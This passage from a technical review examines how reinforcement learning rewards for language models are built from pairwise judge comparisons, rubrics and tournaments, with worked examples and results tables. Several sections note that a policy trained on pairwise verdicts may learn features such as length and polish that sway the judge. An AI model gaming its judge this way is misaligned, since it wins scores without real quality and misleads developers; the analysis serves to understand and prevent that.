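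Jia and colleagues also trained a policy with these comparisons. It averaged 71.3 on five public benchmarks, against 69.4 for a policy trained with the same principles but with a judge that scored each response separately. Half of that gain came from a single benchmark, and the experiment used only one starting model. The judge for the comparisons ran on 128 GPUs and took up 45% of the time in each training step.

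### Ties, order and degree

Every design needs a rule for ties. If the judge can't declare a tie, an arbitrary choice can decide the verdict, as in the last two rows of the memo table. Adding a tie option isn't enough, because a judge may rarely use it, as GPT-5 did in Landesberg's experiment, or use it too often, as Zhao and colleagues' judges did under strict instructions.

Language models often favour a response because of its position. Jia and colleagues judge each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and accept a winner only if it wins in both orders. Otherwise they label the pair "Same", so a pair can be tied even if the judge never declares a tie. *Tournament-GRPO* instead shuffles the responses before each round, which requires no extra calls. If a judge always picks the first of two equal responses, shuffling produces a random winner, while reversing the order gives each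 response one win and so produces a tie.

Reversing the order of the responses doesn't catch every unreliable verdict. A judge that guesses at random will still pick the same winner in both orders half the time, and a judge that always prefers the longer response will always pass. Consistency across orders is therefore evidence against position bias, but not against a bias toward length, confidence or polish.

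The check also discards more pairs in training than on benchmarks. With the same judge, Jia and colleagues got "Same" for 6% to 21% of pairs on their test sets, but during training the share began at about 30%, rose to 45% by step 70 and stayed there. They attribute the difference to the similarity of responses from a single policy. Responses that have also all passed the same rubric may well be even more alike, so a developer who adds this check can expect many groups to remain partly tied.

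The judge also has to be asked how well a response meets each criterion, not just whether it does. Sun and colleagues add a direct preference on each criterion, and Jia and colleagues use a scale from −2 to 2. When the judge gives only an overall verdict, it has to decide whether degree counts, unless the prompt says that it does. The wording of the question can matter on criteria where more is not better. For example, a memo that suggests visiting the prosecutor in one clear sentence fully meets that criterion, but a judge looking for the fuller treatment may reward a page of padding.

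### Whether the rubric makes comparison more accurate

*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) studied comparisons of web pages that models had built on request. Agreement between two experts was 65.0% without a rubric (100 pairs) and 92.0% with a hand-written one (50 pairs). Excluding ties, it was 91.3% without the rubric and 95.5% with it. The rubric therefore seems to have helped mainly in deciding when two pages were equally good, although the samples were small.

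Model judges gained much less. Li and colleagues report that different kinds of guidance only marginally improved a model's comparisons of two pages, and suggest that models have already learned to predict preferences. This is a fairly strong negative result, because the experts who produced the final labels had used rubrics themselves, which should have favoured a judge with the same guidance.

Seeing both pages together made a larger difference. All 17 models in the main test rated pages on the same detailed scales, both one at a time and two at once, and the page with the higher total won. Rating two at once raised every model's agreement with the experts, by 5 to 16 percentage points. The best model reached 70.3%, well below the 84.6% for human judges.

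A poor rubric can make a comparison worse. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models write a rubric from the question alone and then use it to pick the best response. The table shows some of their results beside those of Sun and colleagues, who used RubricBench, a set of 1,147 pairs chosen because their superficial features tend to mislead judges.

| Judge | Source of the rubric | Test | Accuracy without rubric | Accuracy with rubric |
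|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | the judge, from the question | RewardBench 2 | 57.0% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from the question | RewardBench 2 | 57.0% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | the judge, from the question | RewardBench 2 | 68.3% | 68.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | the judge, from the question | RubricBench | 55.2% | 59.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | criteria learned from preferences | RubricBench | 55.2% | 82.8% |
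| GPT-OSS-120B | people | RubricBench | 55.2% | 83.1% |

A rubric written by a stronger model undid the damage to Qwen3-8B but did not raise its average accuracy. Accuracy rose from 30.0% to 41.1% on precise instructions but fell from 69.6% to 53.4% on safety questions. Yue and colleagues had a model classify a sample of failures, and the most common types were missing criteria (34.2%) and misaligned or rigid ones (24.1%). They attribute these failures to the rubric's writer not having seen the responses.

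That can't be the whole explanation, because Sun and colleagues also choose their criteria from the question alone, yet come within 0.3 points of the human-written rubrics. Their criteria come from a bank of 1,024 that a model wrote by contrasting preferred and rejected responses to other questions. It seems to matter that the criteria were selected, at some stage, for telling good responses apart. Criteria such as clarity and completeness rarely do this, because almost any decent answer meets them.

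The benefit also depends on the pairs, since a good rubric helped greatly where surface features misled the judge but hardly at all elsewhere. On three general benchmarks, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% without a rubric, 87.2% with the learned criteria and 78.5% with rubrics it wrote itself.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of expert-written rubrics on comparison. Yue and colleagues explicitly exclude human-written benchmark rubrics from their criticism. Sun and colleagues tested human-written rubrics but do not say the writers were subject experts. The law school experiment that Nagl cites used professors' rubrics in comparisons, but it measured those comparisons against grading with the same rubrics, not against comparisons made without a rubric.

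Human-written rubrics produced a 28-point gain on RubricBench, but the gain is also likely to be smaller when every response has already passed the rubric, because a specific criterion helps most when only one of the two responses meets it.

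## From pairwise verdicts to a ranking and a reward

GRPO needs one number for each response, but a comparison gives only a verdict on a pair. The verdicts are easy to turn into numbers when they all fit a single ranking. Otherwise, the developer's choice of conversion rule can determine which responses training reinforces.

Take four new memos on the New Hampshire charge, all of which meet every criterion. The judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and prefers all three to D. The first three verdicts form a cycle, and a judge doesn't have to be careless to produce one. Suppose the memos differ on three criteria:

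| Criterion | Weight | Memos from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| right to record police | 10 | A, B, C, D |
| the state supreme court's holding | 8 | B, C, A, D |
| the driveway | 7 | C, A, B, D |

Response A beats B on criteria worth 17 of the 25 points, B beats C on 18, and C beats A on 15. Each criterion ranks the three responses consistently, but the weighted votes on the pairs form a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that cycles in language models' choices arise the same way, because a model mixes several orderings that are each consistent.

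### Win rates and fitted scores

The simplest rule is to compare every pair in a group of N responses and reward each response with its win rate:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / (N − 1)

A, B and C each have a win rate of 2/3, and D has 0. GRPO turns these into advantages of +0.58 for A, B and C and −1.73 for D. This is reasonable because the verdicts give no grounds for choosing among the first three. Relabeling A as B, B as C and C as A would leave every verdict the same, so a rule that picks one of them must rely on something other than the verdicts.

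Another option is to fit Bradley-Terry scores to the verdicts. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* chooses the scores s that minimize

−Σ log P(winner beats loser) + (λ/2) Σ s_i²

P is the Bradley-Terry probability of each verdict. The first sum runs over the comparisons, which can carry different weights, and the second sum pulls all scores toward zero. Without the second sum, D's score would fall without limit, because D never wins. If λ is 1, the scores are 0.26 for A, B and C and −0.78 for D. If λ is 0.1, they are 0.66 and −1.99. The size of D's deficit therefore depends on the λ the developer picks, although GRPO's rescaling gives the same advantages for both values.

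When the judge compares every pair equally often, Bradley-Terry scores and win rates rank the responses the same way. Bradley-Terry scores are more useful when some comparisons are missing, because they account for each opponent's strength. A rubric also allows a separate fit for each criterion. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes a method that averages the resulting scores.

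### Tournaments

Comparing every pair is expensive, so some methods hold a knockout tournament instead. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, use one to train agents that plan trips and research questions. The policy writes one response by always taking the most probable next token, and the rest by random sampling. The judge compares each sampled response with the first one, and the resulting scores determine the seeding. The top seed then meets the bottom seed, and so on, with the loser of each match dropping out. Responses that survive longer rank higher, and accumulated scores separate those that go out in the same round. The reward is

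r = 1 − rank / (N − 1)

where the best response has rank 0. Four responses get 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which GRPO turns into advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

With the four memos, the draw decides the winner:

| First round | Champion | Runner-up | Out in the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and C–D | C | A | B and D |
| B–C and A–D | A | B | C and D |
| A–C and B–D | B | C | A and D |

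If D ranks last each time, memo C has an advantage of +1.34 under the first draw and −0.45 under the second. Training would make C more probable after the first draw and less probable after the second, although the verdicts are the same. Seeding makes the draw less random and helps keep strong responses from meeting early, but it can't identify a best memo if the verdicts don't determine one.

*Tournament-GRPO* reduces the effect of the draw by repeating the tournament with new random draws. A response earns one point for each round it wins, and the reward rescales the total points s within the group:

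r = (s − lowest s) / (highest s − lowest s)

After one tournament with the first draw, C has two points, A has one, and B and D have none. B gets the same reward as D, even though the judge prefers B to D. Over all three draws, A, B and C earn three points each and D earns none, which matches the win rates. A few random repetitions will only approximate this.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, use a rule that takes less compute. They pick one response at random and give each of the others +1 if it beats that response and −1 otherwise. If they pick A, only C gets +1, but if they pick D, then A, B and C all do.

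### How often verdicts form cycles

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four language models compare eight machine-written summaries of each of 30 documents. When the models judged coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of the possible sets of three summaries formed a cycle, compared with 25% for random verdicts. But each document had 56 such sets, and between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle. When the models judged fluency, this share reached two-thirds for one judge, probably because nearly all the summaries were fluent and therefore hard to tell apart. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which studies long answers to questions, reports higher rates of cycles, at 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

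*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) finds that inconsistent verdicts come mostly from pairs close in quality, where even a well-calibrated judge often changes its verdict. Cycles may therefore be more common in groups where every response passes than in mixed groups.

A few cycles do little damage to a ranking based on all pairs. Gupta and Kumar found that win rates and Bradley-Terry scores agreed equally well with human rankings, and that reversing the fewest verdicts needed to remove the cycles did not consistently improve results. Cycles are more useful as a warning than as errors to correct. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes how to split a set of verdicts into a part that fits one ranking and parts that are cyclic. For the four memos, the three verdicts against D fit a ranking perfectly, and the other three are entirely cyclic. A developer could reduce the reward when the cyclic part is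 large, but *ArenaRL* and *Tournament-GRPO* don't do this.

### What a ranking leaves out

A ranking gives the order of the responses but not the distance between them. The table shows three groups of four responses with invented quality scores out of 100.

| Quality | Advantages from ranks | Advantages from the quality scores |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 89, 88, 87 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
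| 90, 60, 30, 0 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| 90, 89, 88, 20 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 0.61, 0.58, 0.54, −1.73 |

In the first two rows, GRPO's division by the standard deviation already removes the overall size of the differences. The third row shows that ranks also remove their relative sizes. The response with a quality of 88 is nearly as good as the best one, and the quality scores give it a positive advantage, but its rank gives it a negative one.

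Some developers leave out the division, as in the Dr. GRPO variant. The first group would then produce much smaller updates than the second if the rewards were quality scores. Ranks avoid this difference because the rewards in each group are always 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

This matters most when all the responses pass and are nearly equal, because many of the verdicts will then be wrong, as GPT-5's were on small gaps. Yet a ranking based on such verdicts produces as large an update as a ranking of four very different responses.

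There is some evidence against allowing ties, the obvious remedy. *RankBuffer* (2026) keeps earlier responses to each question in order of quality. The judge places each new response among them, then ranks any new ones that landed in the same interval. When the researchers skipped the second step and let those responses share a rank, the trained policy's average over four benchmarks fell from 57.27 to 54.34. Distinguishing between similar responses evidently helped, at least according to the judge, which was the same model in training and testing.

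### A table of win rates by criterion

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, keep the criteria separate for longer. The judge compares every pair on every criterion, with ties allowed, and the results go into a table M with a row for each response and a column for each criterion. Each entry is a win rate. The method then turns each row into a reward in four steps:

1. It measures how well each criterion separates the responses. The spread σ_k is the standard deviation of column k after rescaling the column to run from 0 to 1.
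2. It reduces the weight of criteria that duplicate one another. If ρ_kl is the correlation between columns k and l, the data-based weight of criterion k is proportional to σ_k × Σ(1 − ρ_kl), where the sum runs over the other criteria.
3. It mixes these weights with the rubric's own weights, in proportions calculated for each group, to get w_k.
4. It divides each column by the square root of its sum of squares and multiplies it by w_k. The highest value in each column makes up an ideal best profile, and the lowest values make up an ideal worst one.

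The reward depends on a response's distance from each profile:

r = (distance from worst) / (distance from best + distance from worst)

On each criterion, the four memos have win rates of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The three columns have equal spreads and equal correlations, so the data-based weights are equal and the mixing formula returns the rubric's weights. The rewards are 0.66 for A, 0.65 for B, 0.57 for C and 0 for D. The rubric's weights break the cycle, but A and B are almost tied, which a ranking would not have shown.

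The method can still exaggerate small differences. Suppose eight memos tie on all five criteria, except that the judge prefers one memo to another on a single criterion. Those two have win rates of 0.57 and 0.43 on that criterion, and the other six have 0.5. Because the ideal profiles come from the group, the rewards are 1 and 0 for the two memos and 0.5 for the rest. The advantages are +1.87, −1.87 and 0, so one of the 140 verdicts determines the whole update.

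### The cost of judging

Comparing all 28 pairs in a group of eight responses, with a separate call for each of five criteria, takes 140 calls, or 280 if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

| Method, for eight responses | Calls in one order | Calls in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| absolute grading, one call per response | 8 | – |
| placing responses among earlier ones (*RankBuffer*) | about 9 | – |
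| comparison with one random response (*Writing-Zero*) | 7 | 14 |
| one knockout between pairs (*Tournament-GRPO*) | 7 | 14 |
| seeded knockout (*ArenaRL*) | 14 | 28 |
| partial schedule (*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*) | 20 | 40 |
| all pairs, one overall verdict | 28 | 56 |
| all pairs, one call for each of five criteria | 140 | 280 |

The partial schedule uses Swiss-style rounds, which compare responses with similar records. Savings grow with the size of the group. With sixteen responses, a seeded knockout takes 30 comparisons, while comparing all pairs takes 120.

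However, the number of calls is a poor guide to training time. In *Tournament-GRPO*, absolute grading took 8 calls per question and 11.5 hours of training, while a single knockout took 7 calls and 59.7 hours. Each round has to wait for the one before, and every call includes at least two long reports. Comparing all pairs took 88.6 hours.

Asking about all the criteria in one call uses far fewer tokens than making a separate call for each criterion. In *MatrixReward*, which used three to five criteria per question, separate calls used 2.00 billion tokens over the training run. One call per pair used 0.52 billion, and the policy's average score was only 0.79 points lower. Absolute grading used 0.07 billion.

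### Training with knockouts

Zhang and colleagues tested *ArenaRL* on 250 travel-planning tasks. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on example solutions, then trained it with Qwen3-Max as judge. For the test, Qwen3-Max and Claude 4 Sonnet compared each result with a stored solution from a stronger model. The score is the share of comparisons the trained model won, leaving out ties.

With groups of eight, the seeded knockout scored 32.5% and comparing all pairs scored 32.9%. An unseeded double-elimination tournament scored 30.2%, Swiss-style rounds 28.3%, and comparison with the single reference response 27.8%. The difference between the top two is too small to mean much, since each was ahead on some types of task and they differed by as much as 6.4 points on a single type.

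With groups of sixteen, *ArenaRL* reached 41.8%, while GRPO with absolute scores stayed at 16.4%, the policy's level before reinforcement learning. This comparison is not entirely fair, because *ArenaRL*'s judge read the reasoning and tool calls as well as the final answer, while the absolute-grading judge read only the answer, and the test covered both process and answer. A later paper, *ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), supplies a better control by training policies with comparisons of final answers alone. These policies reached 25.8% with the *Writing-Zero* rule and 32.2% with win rates over all pairs. Comparison therefore seems to account for much of the improvement, even without the extra information.

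Some of the benefit also carried over to a different judge. On Deep Research Bench, a set of 100 research tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro graded policies that Qwen3-Max had helped to train. The policy trained with absolute grading scored 28.6, the one trained with win rates over all pairs scored 34.1, and the one trained with *ArenaRL* scored 37.6.

Yang and colleagues used the same benchmark for *Tournament-GRPO*, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge in both training and testing. They tried ten tournament settings, varying the number of repetitions and whether the judge saw two or four reports at a time.

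| Reward | After 600 steps | After 1,100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| best absolute grading | 42.79 | 50.71 |
| win rate over all pairs | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| average of the ten tournament settings | 47.1 | 51.8 |
| best tournament setting | 52.28 | 55.09 |

By the later checkpoint, comparing all pairs had lost its lead over the best absolute method, GDPO, which standardizes the scores on each criterion before combining them. The best tournament setting was 4.38 points ahead of GDPO, but the ten settings averaged only about one point ahead, and four of them were behind. More repetitions did not reliably help, and the best setting at 600 steps was not the best at 1,100. Each result comes from a single training run, so part of the 4.38-point lead is probably luck from picking the best of ten settings.

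Yang and colleagues also regraded some of the 600-step policies with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a judge not used in training. The best absolute method scored 33.53, all-pairs comparison scored 35.50, and the four tournament settings scored between 38.64 and 43.06. The tournaments' advantage therefore did not depend on the training judge, though the new judge is from the same model family. On HealthBench-Professional, a medical benchmark, the advantage was much smaller, with the best absolute method scoring 50.55 and the tournaments scoring between 51.05 and 52.54.

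### MatrixReward's gain, benchmark by benchmark

Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,560 general questions, with criteria that another model wrote after reading four answers to each. *MatrixReward* averaged 63.02 on four benchmarks, while the best absolute-grading baseline, a GRPO variant called DAPO, averaged 56.09. Most of that gain came from comparing answers. Training with the win rate from one overall verdict per pair as the reward gave an average of 61.79, so the table of criteria added only 1.23 points. Using a plain weighted average of the table's win rates gave 59.83, which was worse than using the overall verdict. The published scores have no error bars, so differences of this size are hard to judge.

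The gain was also very uneven. *RankBuffer*, which used different training questions and a different judge, shows a similar pattern.

| Benchmark | DAPO | *MatrixReward* | Gain | *RankBuffer*'s gain over DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 68.22 | 85.35 | 17.13 | 8.58 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 33.45 | 41.23 | 7.78 | 3.60 |
| WildBench | 61.07 | 61.83 | 0.76 | 1.96 |
| WritingBench | 61.63 | 63.66 | 2.03 | 1.14 |

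AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard account for 90% of *MatrixReward*'s total gain. In the standard form of both benchmarks, a judge compares the policy's answers with another model's, and the result is reported as a win rate. WritingBench scores each answer separately against criteria written for the question. WildBench has both a pairwise version and one that scores answers separately. *MatrixReward* doesn't specify which version it used, or whether its AlpacaEval results include the optional length correction.

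Training on comparisons may have taught the policy to win them, partly through features such as length and polish that matter less when a judge scores an answer alone. Alternatively, the improvement may have been real but separate scores were too coarse to show it, as with GPT-5's tied scores in Landesberg's study. Win rates can also change a lot when quality changes only a little, so a point on AlpacaEval is not equivalent to a point on WritingBench. Separate scoring can show a large improvement, though, since *ArenaRL* gained about seven points over GRPO on WritingBench after training on writing tasks.

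The choice of judge makes these explanations harder to separate. *MatrixReward* used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for both the training rewards and the test scores. The baselines used the same judge, so this didn't automatically favour comparison. But a policy trained on pairwise verdicts could learn what sways that judge when it sees two answers together, and that would raise its scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. The 6.93-point difference is therefore good evidence that comparison training produces answers this judge prefers, but weaker evidence that people or other models would find them better.

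## Using comparison only to break ties

When comparison decides the whole reward, as in *ArenaRL* and *Tournament-GRPO*, a response that fails a criterion can still rank first if the judge prefers it. A more cautious design ranks responses by their rubric results and uses the judge only to compare responses with the same result.

Suppose memos A and B on the New Hampshire charge meet all five criteria. Memo C is the best written but misses a criterion because it never argues that the indictment fails to allege a mental state. A judge comparing all three might put C first. Under the two-level rule, C comes last and the judge only chooses between A and B. If C also met every criterion, the judge would rank all three.

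The developer has to define "the same result". A memo that misses the right to record police (10 points) gets the same total as one that misses both the driveway (7) and the visit to the prosecutor (3), although they have different faults. This problem doesn't arise when every response passes.

Some rules apply another criterion before the comparison. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) ranks correct solutions above incorrect ones, then sorts the correct ones into bins by length and ranks the bins from shortest to longest. A reward model's preferences count only within a bin. This limits the model's bias toward long answers, but a correct answer with a fuller explanation always ranks below one from a shorter bin.

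### Why the checks have to stay

Comparisons measure how much responses differ, not how good they are. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves this for one kind of reward. A judge reads two responses and scores each from 0 to 10 on every criterion. A program then subtracts one weighted total from the other and gives the winner one or two points, depending on the margin. Adding the same constant to every score on a criterion doesn't change the differences, so the rewards stay the same.

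For example, one group of four memos might score 9, 8, 8 and 7 on their use of the state supreme court's holding, and another group might score 3, 2, 2 and 1. Both groups get the same rewards, although the first is good and the second is bad. Huang and colleagues present the result as a limit on their theory. Their method shifts weight toward criteria that the policy still handles badly, and it needs the absolute scores to identify those criteria.

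GRPO also ignores a group's overall reward level, so the checks give the policy no signal about how good a group is when all its responses pass or all fail. In a mixed group, the checks separate passes from failures. Developers can also use them to skip groups in which every response fails or to judge failures by different standards, and to see whether the policy is improving. Win rates within a group don't measure improvement because they always average one half.

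### Behavioral Self-Rewarding

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* applies the two-level rule to agents that fix software bugs. Its method, Behavioral Self-Rewarding, works as follows:

1. The policy makes eight attempts at a bug, and the project's tests mark each one as a pass (1) or a failure (0).
2. The policy then acts as judge and compares passes with passes and failures with failures. It sees each attempt's actions and their results, without the reasoning, and also a reference solution that it did not have while coding.
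3. For failures, the prompt asks which attempt made more progress toward the real bug. For passes, it asks which one found the cause efficiently and fixed it with less risk to other code. The judge must pick a winner and call the preference slight, clear or strong, which gives the verdict a weight of 1, 2 or 3.
4. A program fits Bradley-Terry scores to the verdicts and standardizes them within each set, so that z_i is the distance from the set's mean in standard deviations. It sets every z_i between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero. This range is called a dead zone. A curve then flattens the larger values.
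5. The program centers the values outside the dead zone and rescales them so that the largest has size 1. The result is q_i, which lies between −1 and 1.

The final reward is

R_i = 1 + a₁q_i for a pass

R_i = a₀q_i for a failure

The amplitudes a₁ and a₀ set the largest possible bonus or penalty. The lowest reward for a pass is 1 − a₁, and the highest for a failure is a₀. Every pass therefore stays above every failure if 1 − a₁ > a₀, or equivalently

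a₀ + a₁ < 1

With both amplitudes at 0.15, passing responses score between 0.85 and 1.15, and failing responses score between −0.15 and 0.15. With both at 0.6, a failing response could score 0.6 while a passing one scores only 0.4.

A weighted rubric leaves less room for a tie-breaking adjustment. The five criteria for the wiretapping memos have a total weight of 37, so two different scores can be as little as 1/37 apart. Using the same amplitude a everywhere preserves their order only if 2a is less than 1/37, so a must be below about 0.0135.

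The table shows the percentage of bugs fixed by policies trained with the tests alone and with the added ranking.

| Policy and training steps | SWE-bench Verified, tests only | With ranking | SWE-bench-Live Lite, tests only | With ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, 270 | 31.0 | 33.2 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, 400 | 32.1 | 34.7 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, 270 | 34.4 | 35.5 | 7.7 | 8.6 |

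The gains are small but all in the same direction. On SWE-bench Verified, the standard deviation over three test runs was between 0.5 and 1.7 points, which reflects random variation in testing but not in training. Ranking added about 20% to the training time, but the 14B policy did better after 270 steps with ranking than after 400 without it. Random bonuses of the same size gave 30.9%, so the judge's preferences evidently mattered.

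However, these policies were trained with a₀ = 0.15 and a₁ = 0, so only failed attempts were ranked. A separate experiment with the 14B policy at 270 steps compared the alternatives. The last column is the percentage of bugs fixed in at least one of three tries.

| Attempts ranked | Average accuracy | Fixed in three tries |
|---|---|---|
| none | 31.0 | 45.0 |
| passes | 32.0 | 44.0 |
| passes and failures | 33.1 | 44.6 |
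| failures | 33.2 | 46.6 |

This is weak evidence for ranking responses that pass. Ranking passes alone raised average accuracy by one point, which could be chance, and lowered the share of problems fixed in three tries by one point. Adding passes to the ranking of failures improved neither measure. But the experiment can't show that ranking passes is useless, because the benchmark only records whether the tests pass and wouldn't register an improvement from a clumsy fix to a clean one.

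### Ranking only the correct answers

Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, give more direct evidence. They trained a 7B model on questions about images, where a program can check the final answer but not the reasoning. In one example, the reasoning arrives at −11, but the final answer is 10, which happens to be correct.

The judge reads all the correct responses to a question together and sorts them into tiers, with ties allowed. Each correct response gets a reward of 1 plus a bonus between −0.5 and 0.5, which is its win rate against the other correct responses minus the average win rate. Wrong answers get 0. If the judge puts all the correct responses in one tier, none of them gets a bonus.

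| Reward | Correct answers (%) | Correct, with consistent reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| final answer only | 53.6 | 47.4 |
| plus a separate score for reasoning | 53.8 | 52.3 |
| plus a ranking of the correct responses | 55.9 | 54.7 |

Ranking raised the share of correct answers with consistent reasoning by 7.3 points, while a separate score from the same judge raised it by 4.9. The 2.4-point difference may not come entirely from comparison. Wrong answers also received the separate score, which ran from 0 to 1, so a wrong answer with excellent reasoning could get the same reward as a correct answer with terrible reasoning. The ranking's two-level rule prevented this, which may explain part of its lead.

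The experiment shows that a policy can benefit when a judge distinguishes between responses that pass a check. But the check covered only the final answer, so the judge could still find serious faults, such as contradictory reasoning, that a good rubric would already have caught.

### How GRPO cancels the size of the bonus

A developer might expect a small bonus to have a small effect. In a mixed group it does, because the gap between passes and failures dominates. In an all-pass group under GRPO, it doesn't. If R_i = 1 + a·q_i, the mean reward is 1 + a·q̄, where q̄ is the mean of the q values, and the standard deviation is a·sd(q). The advantage is then

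A_i = a(q_i − q̄) / (a·sd(q) + ε) = (q_i − q̄) / (sd(q) + ε/a)

The amplitude a appears only in the term ε/a, which is negligible unless a is nearly as small as ε. Reducing the bonus from 0.15 to 0.01 therefore changes almost nothing.

One alternative is a leave-one-out baseline, which subtracts the mean reward of the other N − 1 responses and doesn't divide by the standard deviation:

A_i = R_i − (mean of the others) = a · N/(N − 1) · (q_i − q̄)

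Here the advantage is proportional to a. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out that using this baseline is the same as subtracting the group's mean and rescaling. The difference comes from omitting the division. The table compares the two rules for groups of four, with q values of 1, 0, 0 and −1 in the all-pass groups.

| Group | Rewards | GRPO advantages | Leave-one-out advantages |
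|---|---|---|---|
| two passes, two failures, no bonus | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0.67, 0.67, −0.67, −0.67 |
| all pass, a = 0.15 | 1.15, 1, 1, 0.85 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 | 0.20, 0, 0, −0.20 |
| all pass, a = 0.01 | 1.01, 1, 1, 0.99 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 | 0.013, 0, 0, −0.013 |

Under GRPO, the best and worst passing responses get larger advantages than responses that differ in whether they pass. Behavioral Self-Rewarding avoids this by using the leave-one-out rule. A developer who copied its 0.15 bonus into standard GRPO would get a much stronger tie-breaker than intended.

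Dividing by the standard deviation does the most harm when the differences between rewards are mostly noise. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves that the squared advantages in a group add up to the same total however close the rewards are, as long as the rewards aren't all equal and ε is negligible. In a near-tie, noise can then decide which responses get positive advantages. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two responses, only the sign of the difference remains. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in the update that grows as the variance of the rewards shrinks. For the same amount of underlying noise, halving the standard deviation of the rewards quadruples the bound.

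Experiments support this. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved results when a reward model supplied noisy, continuous scores, but made little difference on mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards. A group in which every response passes and a tie-breaker separates them is much more like the noisy case. *Many Right Answers* analyses another remedy, dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which gives a group with nearly equal rewards little influence.

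### Constraint checks with a writing reward model

A grader can also break ties by scoring each response separately instead of comparing responses directly. In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained creative-writing models with a pass-or-fail check and a preference reward model. A language model checks whether the text obeys every explicit constraint in the prompt, such as a word limit. The reward model, trained on 200,000 human preferences, scores the writing. If every response obeys the constraints, these scores alone determine the ranking.

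If some responses break a constraint, each of them loses a penalty δ, large enough to put it at least γ below the group's new mean:

δ ≥ (n·r_max + n·γ − Σr) / (n − k)

Here n is the size of the group, k is the number of violators, r_max is the highest score among the violators, and Σr is the sum of all the original scores. Suppose two compliant stories score 9 and 2, a violating one scores 8, and γ is 1. The penalty is (24 + 3 − 19) / 2 = 4. The rewards become 9, 2 and 4, with a mean of 5, so GRPO discourages the violating story. But that story still ranks above the weaker compliant one, which the two-level rule would not allow. A penalty of more than 6 would prevent this.

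The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B. The first two benchmarks measure writing quality, and the last two measure how well the model follows instructions.

| Reward | WritingBench | WriteEval (%) | ComplexBench (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| writing score only | 7.05 | 7.95 | 68.42 | 80.41 |
| constraint check only | 5.73 | 1.24 | 83.94 | 82.77 |
| average of the two | 7.13 | 6.40 | 73.91 | 84.04 |
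| *RLMR* without dropping groups | 7.34 | 9.31 | 77.83 | 87.14 |
| full *RLMR* | 7.93 | 11.56 | 79.04 | 86.65 |

The average in the third row comes closer to the two-level rule than *RLMR* does. With both parts scaled from 0 to 1, a compliant response gets at least 0.5 and a violating one at most 0.5. The average still did worse than *RLMR* on all four benchmarks, probably because it can reinforce violations. If one compliant response gets 0.9 and three violating ones get 0.45, 0.1 and 0.1, the mean is 0.39, so the violating response with 0.45 has a positive advantage. Correctly ordered rewards can therefore still encourage violations under GRPO, because training reinforces responses that score above the group mean.

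The mean causes a similar problem for responses that pass. In Behavioral Self-Rewarding, the bonuses in each set add up to zero, so the mean reward equals the share of responses that pass. If seven of eight pass and a₁ = 0.15, the lowest-ranked passing response gets 0.85, which is below the mean of 0.875, so training slightly discourages it. In an all-pass group, any tie-breaker that separates the responses will discourage some of them, even if they are all good.

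### When to leave a tie unbroken

Leaving a tie unbroken avoids discouraging good responses for no reason, but it also ignores any real difference in quality that the judge could have detected. If the judge's errors are random, they tend to cancel out over many prompts, so even a judge that is right 60% of the time pushes the policy in the right direction on average. The random bonuses in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* had almost no effect on average accuracy, though the share of bugs fixed in three tries fell from 45.0% to 42.8%. A consistent bias, such as a preference for length, does not cancel out. Leaving ties alone therefore makes the most sense when the remaining differences are small and the judge's errors all favor the same feature.

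The dead zone in Behavioral Self-Rewarding can't be used to identify a group of nearly equal responses, although it seems designed for this. The program standardizes the scores, which stretches tiny differences to the same size as large ones, and then removes responses near the middle of the set, with z values within 0.5 of zero. In a set of n responses, the squares of the z values average (n − 1)/n, which is at least one half. At least one z value must therefore be 0.71 or more in size, outside the dead zone, unless all the fitted scores are practically identical.

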